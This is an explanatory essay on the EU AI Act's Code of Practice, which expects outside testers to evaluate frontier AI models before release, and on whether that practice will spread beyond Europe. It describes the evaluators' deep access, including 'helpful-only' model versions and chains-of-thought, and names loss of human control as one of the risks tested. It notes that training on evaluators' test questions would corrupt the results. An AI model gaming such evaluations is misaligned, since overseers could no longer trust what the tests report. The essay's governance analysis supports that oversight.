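# The Brussels effect and external evaluation of frontier AI models

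## What the EU expects of external evaluation

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, puts duties on companies that offer the most capable AI models in Europe. Developers who sign the voluntary Code of Practice that accompanies the Act accept, among other things, that people independent of the company should test such a model before it reaches the market. In this external evaluation, outsiders examine a model's dangerous capabilities (for example, whether it can help someone build a biological weapon), its tendencies, or the safeguards that should keep both in check.

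Suppose a company in California is about to release a new model worldwide, and its own staff have spent weeks testing it. The EU now expects outside evaluators to test it too, with deep access to the model and about four weeks to work. The company could make external testing part of how it develops every model, so that customers in Brazil or Japan also get an externally tested model. Or it could treat the tests as a condition of entering the EU market, launch elsewhere first, and bring in the evaluators only for the European release. It might also have brought in outside evaluators anyway, for reasons unrelated to the EU.

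The Brussels effect is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, and it takes two forms. The *de facto* Brussels effect occurs when companies apply an EU rule outside the EU, where no law requires it, because one standard suits them better than several. An example would be a Californian company that has outsiders test every model it releases anywhere because the EU expects this in Europe. The *de jure* Brussels effect occurs when other governments adopt rules modelled on EU law, as California's legislature would if it wrote the EU's expectation into a statute.

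Anu Bradford, the legal scholar who coined the term "Brussels effect", expected its de facto form only under certain conditions. One is low divisibility, which means that a company cannot easily meet a rule in one market without changing what it does in others.

### The models and the companies

A general-purpose AI model can do a wide range of tasks, and other products can build on it. The language models behind chatbots are an example. The AI Act singles out general-purpose models with systemic risk. In its questions and answers on the Act, the European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models of the day, or from other models with an equivalent impact. A model is presumed to belong to this class if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps), a threshold that is under review, according to a Commission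 fact page. Only a few companies build such models, mostly frontier developers, which train general-purpose models at or near the highest level of capability.

Placing a model on the market triggers the developer's duties, wherever the company has its headquarters. This means making the model available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. The AI Office, a part of the European Commission, supervises these models.

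### Statute, recital and Code

"The EU requires external testing" is a common shorthand, and it runs together three texts of very different force.

Article 55 of the Act is binding. Its opening clauses, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk*, require developers to evaluate their models using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". This includes conducting and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at Union level from a model's development, placing on the market or use. These clauses do not specify who must do the testing, so a developer could comply with them fully by having its own employees run every test.

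The Act first mentions external testing in recital 114, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede its articles. Recitals guide the reading of the articles but create no duties. The European Commission's copy of *Recital 114* states that developers should perform the necessary evaluations, in particular before they first place a model on the market, "as appropriate, through internal or independent external testing". On its face, the "or" lets a developer choose either kind, although "as appropriate" leaves the Commission some room to argue that in-house testing was not enough for a particular model.

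Only the Code makes external evaluation the normal case, and this was contentious from the start. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the Code's first draft called for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for instance by the AI Office and third-party evaluators, and noted that the Act itself did not yet provide for such external audits. The Safety and Security chapter of the final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, July 2025) in effect replaced the recital's "or" with "and". Under Appendix 3.5, signatories (developers who have signed the Code, or this chapter of it) ensure that qualified outsiders evaluate the model "in addition to internal model evaluations", unless one of two exemptions applies.

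According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the AI Board, on which the member states sit, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance with the Act. The Code is still voluntary, and Samwald and colleagues themselves state that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The legislature has not since moved external evaluation into the binding text. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, left Article 55 unchanged but rewrote a paragraph of Article 56. The Commission must now assess whether the codes of practice cover the duties in Article 55 and publish its view of their adequacy.

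So a developer that brings in outside testers for a launch in Tokyo because of the EU is following a practice that rests on a voluntary commitment even within the EU. Some observers still expected the practice to spread. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wrote in July 2025 that the chapter might indicate the norms that shape global expectations for frontier AI. This was a forecast, since the duties had not yet begun to apply.

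### Choosing the evaluators

External evaluation under Appendix 3.5 is part of what Samwald and colleagues call the full systemic risk assessment and mitigation process. A signatory completes this process at least once before placing a model on the market. It repeats the process when something has seriously undermined its reasons for thinking the risks acceptable, or when a periodic update of its reporting is due, but it need not redo parts that are still valid. Appendix 3.5 does not cover the lighter, often automated checks that developers run during training.

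The expectation applies risk by risk. Every signatory must consider four risks:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale cyber attacks
- manipulation of large populations or of high-stakes decision-makers

A company must also add any other risks it identifies for its own model. If a group of biologists has tested the Californian company's model for weapons knowledge, the company must still have the model's hacking ability externally evaluated, and will probably need a second group to do it.

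To count as "independent external", a person or organisation must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory, its subsidiaries or its associates. They must also be free from the signatory's control in reaching conclusions, backed by contractual safeguards and conflict-of-interest policies. The definition does not make entirely clear when payment creates financial dependence. A single fee for one piece of work presumably does not, or hardly anyone could do the job commercially, but an evaluator that relies on one developer's contracts for most of its income is presumably dependent on it. Many cases will fall between these two, and the Code provides no test, such as a percentage of revenue, for deciding them.

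The definition also sets no condition on location, so a team in Berkeley or London can do the work just as one in Berlin can. Nothing in the text prevents a developer from using the same round of tests for its launches in Europe and elsewhere.

Besides being independent, evaluators need significant expertise in the risk at hand, as well as skill and experience in evaluating models. They must have information security protocols in place and agree to protect any commercially confidential information they need. Appendix 3.4, on evaluation teams, indicates the level of expertise expected: a doctorate, peer-reviewed publications or equivalent experience; having designed a published and recognised evaluation method for the risk; or three years of work in a directly relevant field. These qualifications are indicative, and because the field is young, equivalent experience from neighbouring fields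 is also acceptable. The Code sets up no register of approved evaluators, so the developer chooses them and explains the choice to the AI Office in its report on the model.

### What the evaluators receive

External evaluators who can only type questions into the finished product may learn little, because its safeguards will block many of the answers that matter. To address this, the Code gives them the same entitlements that Appendix 3.4 gives a company's own evaluation teams.

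The first of these is access to the model. As appropriate, this includes its activations and gradients (internal numbers that show how it processes an input and how its output would shift if its parameters changed), its logits (the raw scores from which it picks each next word) and its chains-of-thought (the reasoning that many models write out before they answer). It also includes the version with the fewest safety mitigations. Developers often have a "helpful-only" version, trained to follow instructions but not to refuse dangerous ones. Testing it shows more accurately what a determined attacker could get out of the model after breaking its safeguards. Such deep access is a security risk, so signatories are to take protective measures, and they may run background checks on people who could read or alter the model's unreleased parameters.

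Evaluators also receive information, as appropriate to the risk and the method. This includes the model's specifications, including the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model), relevant training data, test sets and the results of earlier evaluations. They get computing power to run long tests and repeat them, and engineering support to find software bugs or refusals that would make the model look weaker than it is. The developer may take the evaluators' word that they have enough staff.

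Evaluators must also have enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, so a developer could defend a shorter period for a well-rehearsed test, and the AI Office could object to 20 days for a new and difficult one. Allowing this time is likely to be one of the more burdensome parts of the expectation for a company racing a competitor to release.

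Under Appendix 3, external evaluators must meet the same standards as internal ones. Their results should be accurate in the test setting, informative about the model's behaviour outside it, and reproducible by others. Evaluators should also put at least as much effort into drawing out the model's abilities as the misuse actors in the relevant risk scenario would. Where a developer's case for release relies on its safeguards, the evaluations must test how well those safeguards withstand attack.

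Finally, signatories must not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of the evaluators' test runs without express permission. The drafters' stated reason is to protect the integrity of the evaluation. Presumably they worry that a developer that has seen the questions could train its next model on them, deliberately or by accident, so that the test would measure how well the model had memorised them.

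The evaluators still have no veto. The developer decides whether the risks are acceptable and whether to release the model, but it must tell the AI Office whether and how the evaluators' findings affected that decision.

### Two ways to go without

A signatory needs no external evaluation for a given risk if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model, which is in essence a model already accepted as safe enough under the Code. The comparison relies largely on light-weight benchmarks. The newer model must score no higher on them than the reference model, apart from minor gains that add no material risk. The exemption suits smaller or cheaper versions of an existing model, but a developer will find it hard to use for a new flagship that is clearly more capable than its previous models.

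The other exemption covers a developer that looked for evaluators and failed to appoint any. It must have started the search early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. If it still has no evaluator, it may go ahead, but it must account for the extra uncertainty of having no outside check when it decides whether the risks are acceptable.

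If the Californian company follows both example periods, opening a public call for 20 business days and then giving the evaluators another 20, it needs to begin at least eight working weeks before launch, plus time to choose among applicants and sign contracts. Companies with standing arrangements with evaluators can skip most of the first four weeks.

The failed-search exemption is probably the weakest part of Appendix 3.5. There are few qualified evaluators, and the exemption covers any failure to appoint them after a proper search, whether the developer found no competent applicant or offered terms that no competent applicant would accept. The developer must supply a justification, and whether the exemption becomes a loophole depends on how closely the AI Office reads it. Smaller companies may ask the AI Office for help with finding or supporting evaluators.

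### After release

Measure 3.5, which is separate from Appendix 3.5, covers the period after a model goes on the market. Signatories give an adequate number of independent external evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market, its chains-of-thought where these exist, and the corresponding version with the fewest safety mitigations. Signatories can provide this access through an API, on their own premises or hardware, or by publishing the model's parameters. They publish criteria for assessing evaluators' applications, and may set stricter criteria and admit fewer people for the version with the fewest mitigations.

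These terms are closer to those of academic research than to those of a commissioned test. Signatories may look at evaluators' results only to assess and reduce systemic risk, and may not train on the test data without permission. They also promise not to retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators for testing or publishing. Evaluators lose that protection if they intentionally disrupt the service, misuse user data, create a significant danger to the public or use findings as a threat. They must also follow the developer's published procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities, which may not delay publication for more than 30 business days after the developer learns of the findings, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary.

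A developer does not have to give outside evaluators this access to a similarly safe or safer model, but it must still monitor the model after release by other means. Failing to find outside evaluators is not a listed exception, so a developer that released a model without outside testing must still give outside evaluators access to it afterwards.

### What reaches the AI Office, and what reaches the public

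Signatories send the AI Office a Model Report, a document on the model's risks, tests and safeguards, by the time they place the model on the market. Under the terms that Samwald and colleagues set, they may redact it only where national security laws require this. On external evaluation it contains:

- any available reports from the outside evaluators, so far as existing confidentiality obligations permit
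- a description of the access and resources that the evaluators had, unless the evaluators send this to the AI Office directly
- the reasons for choosing them, or, if there were none, the reasons why an exemption applied
- an account of whether and how their input informed the decision to release

The report must also include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A developer that isn't allowed to store the evaluators' data can hardly draw these samples itself, so its contract with the evaluators presumably has to provide for them.

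A developer may submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it gives the AI Office an interim version and the Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim version must explain why the developer is releasing the model, including how outside evaluators influenced the decision, but the evaluators' reports can follow later. For its most capable models, the developer must update the report at least every six months, unless the model has not changed, the developer will release a more capable one in less than a month, or the model counts as similarly safe or safer for every risk.

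The public gets much less information, because signatories publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". They may remove sensitive commercial information or anything that would weaken the safeguards. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment and the mitigations at a high level. The Code does not require developers to name the evaluators in the summary or to publish the evaluators' findings, though evaluators keep control over publishing their own reports. Public documents may therefore understate how much external evaluation takes place.

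### Developers that do not sign

A developer that doesn't sign the Code still has every duty in Article 55. The article's second paragraph, quoted here from an unofficial copy headed *Article 55*, requires developers that follow neither an approved code nor a European harmonised standard to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" for the European Commission to assess. Similarly, xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. The Commission says signing the Code reduces administrative burden and increases legal certainty.

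A non-signatory could argue that it need not use external evaluators, since Article 55 does not mention them and recital 114 accepts internal testing. The Commission could answer that evaluations must reflect the state of the art, and that internal testing alone no longer does so once the leading developers routinely use outside evaluators. The non-signatory could reply that "state of the art" in the article describes protocols and tools, not the people who use them. On the wording alone, the non-signatory seems to have the stronger argument. But the Commission assesses whether the alternative means of compliance are adequate, so a cautious company may prefer to commission an external evaluation rather than rely on that argument.

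### The Commission's powers since August 2026

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties for new models have applied since 2 August 2025, while models released before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce these duties for the first year. Since 2 August 2026 it can request information and access to a model to evaluate it, require a developer to take measures to reduce risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model from the EU market, and impose fines. The European Commission says in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* that its first tool of choice is technical compliance dialogues with developers, and that it reserves these powers for cases where dialogue is not enough.

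*Article 92* lets the AI Office conduct compulsory external evaluations of models after consulting the AI Board. It can do so to check compliance when a developer has not supplied sufficient information, or to investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises it. The Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and can request access to the model through APIs or other technical means, including source code. The request must state the legal basis, the reasons, the deadline and the fines for refusal. Before making the request, the AI Office may hold a structured dialogue with the developer about its internal testing and safeguards.

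Under Article 92, the Commission chooses the evaluators, whereas under Appendix 3.5 of the Code the developer does. Developers that never signed the Code cannot refuse an Article 92 evaluation. But Article 92 is a power to investigate particular cases, so a developer can release many models without ever being evaluated under it. Only the Code makes external evaluation a routine step before release.

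Under *Article 101*, the European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes EUR 500 million, so a company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion could be fined up to EUR 600 million. The Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently infringes the Act, withholds or falsifies information, ignores a measure the Commission has requested, or refuses access for an evaluation under Article 92. Breaking a commitment in the Code is not a separate ground for a fine, but the Commission must take such commitments into account when it sets the amount. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

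## The case for one worldwide evaluation practice

Once external evaluators have tested a model for its European launch, their findings hold for the same model in every other country. A model that can explain how to culture a dangerous pathogen to a user in France can also explain it to a user in Nigeria. So a developer that has paid for the tests already has most of what it needs to offer an externally evaluated model everywhere. To follow a different practice outside Europe, it would have to set up a second release process.

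This view relies on a mechanism that Bradford describes in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) and in a shorter version of that article, *Exporting Standards* (2014). She places it somewhere between cooperation and coercion. Foreign companies would often prefer a different rule, but they comply because leaving the European market would cost them more. They then apply the new standard everywhere because following one standard is cheaper than following two.

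The reception of the Code of Practice fits the first half of this account. Google committed to signing the Code even though its executive Kent Walker warned that it risked slowing Europe's development and deployment of AI. The Chatham House comment *The EU's new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025) reports that many companies were ultimately willing to sign rather than risk non-compliance or damage to their reputations. But signing commits a company only in Europe and does not show that it will apply the practice elsewhere.

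### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford doesn't expect every EU rule to spread. She names five conditions, and external evaluation meets some of them more comfortably than others.

The first is market size. The EU must buy enough of a company's output that losing access would cost the company more than complying. Each company's own sales therefore matter. American carmakers sold almost no cars in the EU, so its rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars hardly affected them, whereas Japanese and Korean manufacturers with a strong European presence adapted. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are closer to the Japanese carmakers, since they already have customers across Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, put the EU's share of the global AI market at 15% or more. The estimate is old and rough, but even a much smaller share would presumably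 be worth more to a large developer than a few weeks of outside testing would cost.

Regulatory capacity is the expertise and resources to enforce a rule, including the power to shut out companies that break it. The European Commission has had such powers over general-purpose models since August 2026. Its capacity to enforce external evaluation is weaker, because skipping an evaluation is not in itself a ground for a fine.

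The Brussels effect also requires the EU to prefer stricter rules than other governments do, because a company that meets the strictest rule will usually meet the laxer ones too. In November 2024, Paskov, Berglund and colleagues described the EU as the first and only jurisdiction to mandate evaluations of general-purpose models. The EU doesn't have to be the strictest on every point. Bradford notes that when different governments are stricter on different points, companies that cannot separate their markets may end up following a standard higher than any single regulator required.

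The rule must also apply to inelastic targets, meaning those that can't easily move away to escape it. Capital can move, so a high tax on financial transactions might only drive trading elsewhere. European consumers mostly stay where they are, so a frontier developer that moved its headquarters would still have the same duties. It can, however, delay its release in Europe. Siegmann and Anderljung thought that costly rules might lead some suppliers to launch in other markets first, which is an easy way to avoid a rule about testing before release.

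These conditions only explain why a company complies in Europe. For the rule to spread, compliance must also be non-divisible: the company must be unable to keep two standards, or find it more expensive than keeping one. Bradford distinguishes three reasons for this:

- Legal: two companies cannot merge in one country and stay separate in another. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, the deal was dead worldwide, although the American authorities had cleared it.
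- Technical: Google, in her account, had difficulty isolating its European data collection and so adjusted its global operations to EU privacy standards.
- Economic: Dow Chemical brought all its production into line with REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, wherever it sold the product.

External evaluation seems non-divisible mainly for technical and economic reasons. The same trained model serves customers on several continents, and what evaluators learn about its abilities doesn't depend on where the customer lives. Other parts of the practice, such as the release date, are easier to confine to one market. Bradford warns that such technical obstacles may not last, since they give companies a reason to develop products that are easier to divide. Critics such as Alex Engler and Marco Almada are more sceptical about the AI Act's reach.

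### One product or several

Bradford's examples came from fields such as chemicals, mergers and privacy. Siegmann and Anderljung, who worked at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute and the Centre for the Governance of AI, applied her account to AI and turned non-divisibility into a comparison of costs. A company that stays in the EU can sell its EU-compliant product elsewhere too, or it can make a second product for the rest of the world. On their account it will keep to one product when

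R₁ − V₁ > R₂ − V₂ − F − D

R₁ is the revenue that the compliant product would earn outside the EU, and V₁ is the variable cost of compliance there, which grows with sales. R₂ and V₂ are the same quantities for a separate, non-compliant product. F is the fixed cost of making that second product meet other countries' rules, and D is the duplication cost of running two products side by side. The fixed cost of complying with EU law appears on neither side because the company pays it either way.

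Many rules have a high V₁. Siegmann and Anderljung give the example of content moderation. Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 moderators, according to one 2021 report, and that number would have to grow almost in proportion to its users. Evaluating a model costs the same whether ten million or a billion people later use it, so V₁ for evaluation is close to zero.

The difficulty lies in R₁. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new model would bring in an extra $10 million per business day outside the EU. If the developer delays the worldwide launch by 20 business days for external testing, it forgoes $200 million, which is probably far more than it would spend on running two release schedules. If the evaluators work alongside the company's own testers and the delay is only two business days, it forgoes $20 million, and a single schedule starts to look sensible. The case for one worldwide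 practice is therefore much stronger for developers that build external evaluation into their normal timetable, with evaluators already under contract, than for those that bring evaluators in at the last minute.

How early a product has to "fork" into two versions also matters. Tesla could satisfy European limits on driver assistance with a software update that left its cars elsewhere unchanged. A rule that affects training data or the training process is harder to confine to Europe, since the company would have to train two models. An evaluation doesn't change the model, but the developer's response to it might. If evaluators found a dangerous ability that only retraining could remove, customers everywhere would probably get the retrained model. If a filter on the model's answers were enough, the developer could apply it only in Europe.

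The closest analogy in Siegmann and Anderljung's report is with medical devices. Much of the cost of developing a device goes into studies that show it to be safe and effective. Repeating those studies because of a change to the device would be very expensive, so companies tend to make one device that satisfies both American and European regulators. A frontier developer that made a separate model for Europe might likewise have to repeat its evaluations, because the results for one version might not apply to the other.

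They also expected rules to spread more readily in industries with a few large companies, because those companies can more easily settle on the same approach and then needn't fear a rival that skips the expense. Their example is the EU's code of conduct on illegal hate speech online, which Google and Facebook applied worldwide. The frontier AI industry is similarly concentrated, but one strong competitor outside the arrangement is enough to put companies that wait at a disadvantage again.

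Siegmann and Anderljung thought the rules in the draft AI Act most likely to spread beyond the EU were those on risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity in "high-risk" systems, the draft's category for uses such as medical devices and hiring. Rules on training data might spread too, unless they pushed companies to train on European data. Siegmann and Anderljung expected the outright bans to have little effect outside the EU. They expected a weak effect at most from the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot, because a company can comply by showing a line of text only to Europeans. Rules on credit scoring and most government uses seemed unlikely to spread because those markets are national or regional.

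Siegmann and Anderljung drew these conclusions tentatively in August 2022, before the EU had any rules on general-purpose models. The Commission's draft of April 2021 contained none. Amendments were circulating, and two successive Council presidencies had taken opposite positions on whether to regulate such models. Siegmann and Anderljung considered a worldwide effect likely for some "foundation models", the large general models on which other companies build products, because customers would need a compliant base for high-risk products. The draft also let most providers of high-risk systems certify themselves, so the report contains no forecast about outside testers of the kind the Code now expects.

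The comparison of costs also applies to external evaluation of frontier AI models. So does the observation that a company which sets up a risk management process for Europe will often use it everywhere, since most of the expense is in setting it up. The market estimates and the forecasts for particular industries are of little use here.

### The cheapest way to satisfy several regulators

Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage*, applies the argument to the evidence about a model rather than the model itself. He imagines a compliance team at a frontier developer preparing its first Model Report for the AI Office, which it can write for the EU alone or in a form that other regulators can also read and accept. Christoph argues that if satisfying the EU costs less than maintaining separate tests and documents for each country, the European version will spread even where no government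 formally adopts it.

His condition is that the results be portable, meaning that a regulator elsewhere can interpret an evaluation done for the EU and decide whether it is good enough without ordering a new one. He therefore wants every Model Report to contain a standard summary of the evaluation. The summary would specify the model version, the evaluators' access, the methods they used to draw out the model's abilities, the statistical tests and the hazards covered. An official in Tokyo or Canberra could then compare it with local requirements. If the AI Office accepts free-form reports instead, each country will design its own template and the compliance team will have to prepare five different packages.

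Christoph wants a common way of reporting tests, but he isn't asking for everyone to run the same ones, since different methods can reveal different risks. He called on the AI Office to publish a reporting template before its enforcement powers began in August 2026, to endorse minimum working conditions for outside evaluators, and to start on a light accreditation that a new evaluator could complete within six months.

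Part of this builds on a proposal from RAND, an American policy research organisation. Paskov and colleagues, most of them RAND fellows, observed in 2024 that no standards existed to ensure the quality or legitimacy of evaluations of general-purpose models. They proposed an EU taskforce, within the bodies that the AI Act set up, to develop such standards. It would work towards internal validity (whether a test supports the conclusion drawn from it), external validity (whether the conclusion holds outside the test), reproducibility and portability. RAND's follow-up, *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025), collects practices for designing, implementing, executing and documenting evaluations. Its stated aims include validity and reproducibility but not portability, which Christoph needs most.

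The Model Report already covers some of what Christoph wants in his summary, but a regulator in Canberra would see only what the developer chose to publish or send.

Christoph's argument also implies a limit. Reusing European evidence saves a company money only where somebody else asks for evidence, because elsewhere it is cheaper to do nothing. Christoph concedes that his logic applies best to countries that import AI, since those with domestic AI industries may prefer their own evaluation schemes even if they cost more. That leaves out the United States and China, where most frontier developers are based. His argument is best read as a forecast that depends on the AI Office and its counterparts doing their part, and it explains the spread of documents better than the spread of testing to places with no rules.

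### Liability, customers and lobbying

The most intuitive reason for a single practice, apart from the cost of producing a model or a report, is liability. Suppose a developer has outsiders test all its European releases for help with cyber attacks but omits that test for a model it sells only in the United States, and somebody uses the model to shut down a hospital. The hospital's lawyers would surely ask why the company skipped a check it knew how to do. Siegmann and Anderljung similarly argue that if a company discovers a risk in Europe, an American court might hold that it had good reason to expect the same problem in the United States.

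This is conjecture, and even the direction of the effect is uncertain. Siegmann and Anderljung speculate that a company might respond by separating its European products and risk teams from the rest, so that nobody could apply the European findings elsewhere. They also report that scholars have struggled to show that liability rules change what companies do at all.

Customers may matter more. A bank with offices in Toronto and Frankfurt would presumably rather review one set of evaluation results than two, and would question why a supplier could produce them for only one office. There is some evidence for the general mechanism, but none of it concerns outside testing of AI models. Buyers in Australia and New Zealand treat the CE mark, which shows that a product meets EU safety rules, as a sign of quality, and Nestlé drew criticism for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries.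 It remains an assumption that business customers ask for outside tests of AI models and would switch suppliers without them.

An opinion piece in The Brussels Times cites a more recent analysis by the Thomson Reuters Foundation, which covered almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mention the AI Act in their disclosures have their headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States. Companies abroad are therefore paying attention to the Act, but this is weak evidence of how they behave outside Europe. A company can mention a law without changing what it does, and many of these companies may fall under the Act through their European business.

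Finally, Bradford describes exporters that adjust to EU standards and then lobby their own governments to adopt the same standards, so that domestic competitors lose their advantage. An American developer that waits for its evaluators before releasing a model would have the same motive if a rival with no European customers could release immediately. If the lobbying succeeded, the de facto Brussels effect would become a de jure one, and the developer would gain nothing from a separate practice.

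The evidence for lobbying is better than the evidence for liability, but most of it comes from outside the EU. Siegmann and Anderljung found that this route was common for American and Californian rules but had been demonstrated for only one EU regulation, an environmental management and auditing scheme. After the EU adopted the GDPR, its data protection law, some large technology companies called for an American equivalent. But calling for a law takes less effort than helping to pass one, and a company may want a national rule mainly to avoid fifty different state rules.

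### What the view predicts

If developers keep one worldwide practice because of the EU, several things should be observable:

- Signatories launch new models in the EU and elsewhere at about the same time, after the external evaluation. They don't release a model in other markets while the evaluators are still at work for Europe.
- Models that a company sells only outside the EU get external evaluation of the same depth, with similar access and time.
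- After the Code appeared in July 2025, outside testing everywhere moves towards its particular terms, such as about 20 business days for the evaluators and access to the version with the fewest safeguards.
- Developers with large European sales follow this pattern more closely than those with few or none.
- Developers reuse their European evaluation reports with other governments, and some of them lobby for equivalent rules at home.

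These predictions differ in how strong the evidence for them would be. A simultaneous launch is weak evidence, because a company that had always used outside testers would launch the same way. A shift towards the Code's terms would be harder to explain without the EU, especially at a developer that had previously given evaluators a few days with the finished product. Companies could most easily cut back on outside testing for models sold only outside the EU. If signatories routinely release such models without outside testing, or give evaluators less time and access, they are not applying one practice worldwide.

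## The case for complying market by market

A developer that has signed the Code could launch a model in the United States before outside evaluators start work. The Code requires the evaluation before the model goes on the EU market and sets no date for any other market. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a new model would earn $10 million per business day outside the EU and $2 million inside it. If the company delays the launch everywhere for 20 business days, it forgoes $240 million. If it delays only the EU launch, it forgoes $40 million and still keeps all its commitments.

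People who expect market-by-market compliance think such savings will usually lead companies to choose it. They can accept that the EU is a large market and that companies will obey its rules there. But they doubt that Bradford's condition of non-divisibility is met, because software makes it cheap to maintain two standards.

### Conveyor belts and code

Alex Engler, then a fellow at the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, made this case in his 2022 paper *The EU AI Act will have global impact, but a limited Brussels Effect*. He took the main duties in the draft Act one group at a time and asked what a company with customers inside and outside Europe would do about each.

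Engler expected EU rules to have a clear worldwide effect on AI in goods that EU safety law already covered, such as cars, medical devices and industrial machinery. A second version of such a product needs a separate production line with its own tests and safety processes, so it is usually cheaper to make one version for everyone. Even here, he thought the EU wouldn't set the rules alone, since foreign manufacturers, international standards bodies and foreign governments would try to shape the technical standards.

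Engler expected software that helps to make decisions about people, for example in hiring, lending or education, to change worldwide only where the service was globally interconnected, because he considered code far more flexible than a production line. His example was LinkedIn, whose algorithms recommend job candidates and place job advertisements using data from one worldwide network of users. The European part of that network is hard to separate out, so a change made for the EU would reach more or less the whole platform. LinkedIn and its parent company, Microsoft, would then have good reason to oppose laws elsewhere that conflicted with the EU's.

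His contrasting example was a developer that builds hiring systems for a multinational company. The developer already makes many separate models for different job openings and perhaps for different regions, if only because applicants write in different languages. It could follow the Act for the models its client uses in the EU and choose which requirements to follow for the rest. Engler thought it might keep performance logs everywhere, because logging is useful to the company and easy to extend once it exists. But he thought it might take less care over data and model testing where no regulator could check, and that many companies would skip human oversight and active quality management outside the EU because of the expense. When he debated Anderljung at Stiftung Neue Verantwortung, a Berlin think tank, in November 2022, he said a company would leave out the expensive parts because "no one's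 holding our feet to the fire" (*Transkript zur SNV Policy Debatte "Der Brüssel-Effekt"*).

Engler thought the duty to tell people they are talking to a chatbot would have more of a worldwide effect than Siegmann and Anderljung expected. He expected most websites to show the notice to everybody, because nobody would build a separate chatbot to avoid one line of text. He was less sure about phone apps, which companies often already make country by country. By this reasoning, a company that can vary a practice by region will do so only if that saves it something worthwhile.

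External evaluation takes more work than the line of text, because a developer has to arrange it again for each new flagship model, find competent people for each risk, and give them weeks of access. That puts it with the duties that Engler thought companies would drop outside Europe. He explicitly included model testing, by which he meant the companies' own tests. Bringing in outsiders takes more time and exposes more of the company's secrets, so his argument should apply at least as strongly to external evaluation.

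### One trained model for every market

Engler was writing about AI systems that companies build for a particular use, but frontier developers don't train a separate model for each country or customer. Anderljung pointed out in the Berlin debate that retraining a model for one region is very expensive, so in this respect a frontier model seems closer to LinkedIn than to the hiring systems.

Chatbots resemble LinkedIn only in part. LinkedIn is hard to divide because its users form one network, in which a recruiter in Paris may be looking for candidates in Toronto. Chatbot users aren't connected in this way, so someone in Lyon loses nothing if people in Lagos have a slightly different version or got theirs a month earlier. Chatbot users do share a training run that would be expensive to repeat, but the trained model is surrounded by a great deal of ordinary software, which is as flexible as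 Engler said.

So his side has a reply. Even with a single trained model, a company can vary at least five things by region:

- access, by offering the model to European customers later, or only to some of them
- features, by leaving out a tool that lets the model operate a computer or run code
- safeguards, by filtering answers more strictly in one place than in another
- release dates, as in the example of the American launch
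- paperwork, since the Model Report goes only to the AI Office

Of these, features may make it hardest for one evaluation to serve the whole world. A model with tools can do things that the same model without them can't. If a developer sold a plain version in Europe and a version with hacking tools in the United States, an evaluation of the European version could miss much of what the American one could do.

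Engler was unsure whether a company that sells staff-management software to multinationals would comply with the Act for all its clients or charge more for a subscription that covered use in the EU. A frontier developer could likewise treat external evaluation as a cost of serving Europe and pass it on to European customers.

The strength of this reply depends on the model. If the developer will sell the model everywhere, complying market by market mainly saves time, because the evaluation has to take place eventually. The developer avoids the evaluation entirely only if the model will never go on sale in the EU. Engler and Anderljung also disagree less than the titles of their reports suggest. Anderljung said in the debate that they might agree on all the facts and differ only in how they summed them up.

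### Fewer governments that ask

If Canada, Japan and Brazil all expected external evaluation, a company would gain little from limiting it to Europe. The de jure Brussels effect, in which other governments copy EU rules, therefore also affects whether companies comply market by market.

The legal scholar Marco Almada (2025), in *The EU AI Act in a Global Perspective*, expects the Act to have some influence, but less than the GDPR had, partly because the Act depends on institutions that few other countries have. It has 113 articles and 13 annexes, and it relies on EU bodies, national authorities in 27 countries, private standards organisations and decades of experience with product safety law. A country that copied the text could still lack the people to enforce it.

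His other reason is that the Act contains compromises that made sense mainly in Europe. For example, France and Germany, among others, didn't want the rules on general-purpose models to burden local start-ups, and the dispute almost derailed the whole law before negotiators settled on a limited set of duties. Lawmakers in Brasília or Seoul have no particular reason to adopt that compromise. In the published version of the chapter, *The EU AI Act in a global perspective* (2026), Almada also lists the geopolitical context as an obstacle and concludes that for most countries, copying the Act may be neither necessary nor sufficient.

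The point about institutions is weaker for frontier models than for the other systems the Act covers. The AI Office alone supervises frontier models, and evaluators can work from anywhere, so another government could ask for the same tests without rebuilding the European system. It would still need officials who can interpret the results. Almada himself mentions that countries short of expertise might follow the EU to benefit from its work.

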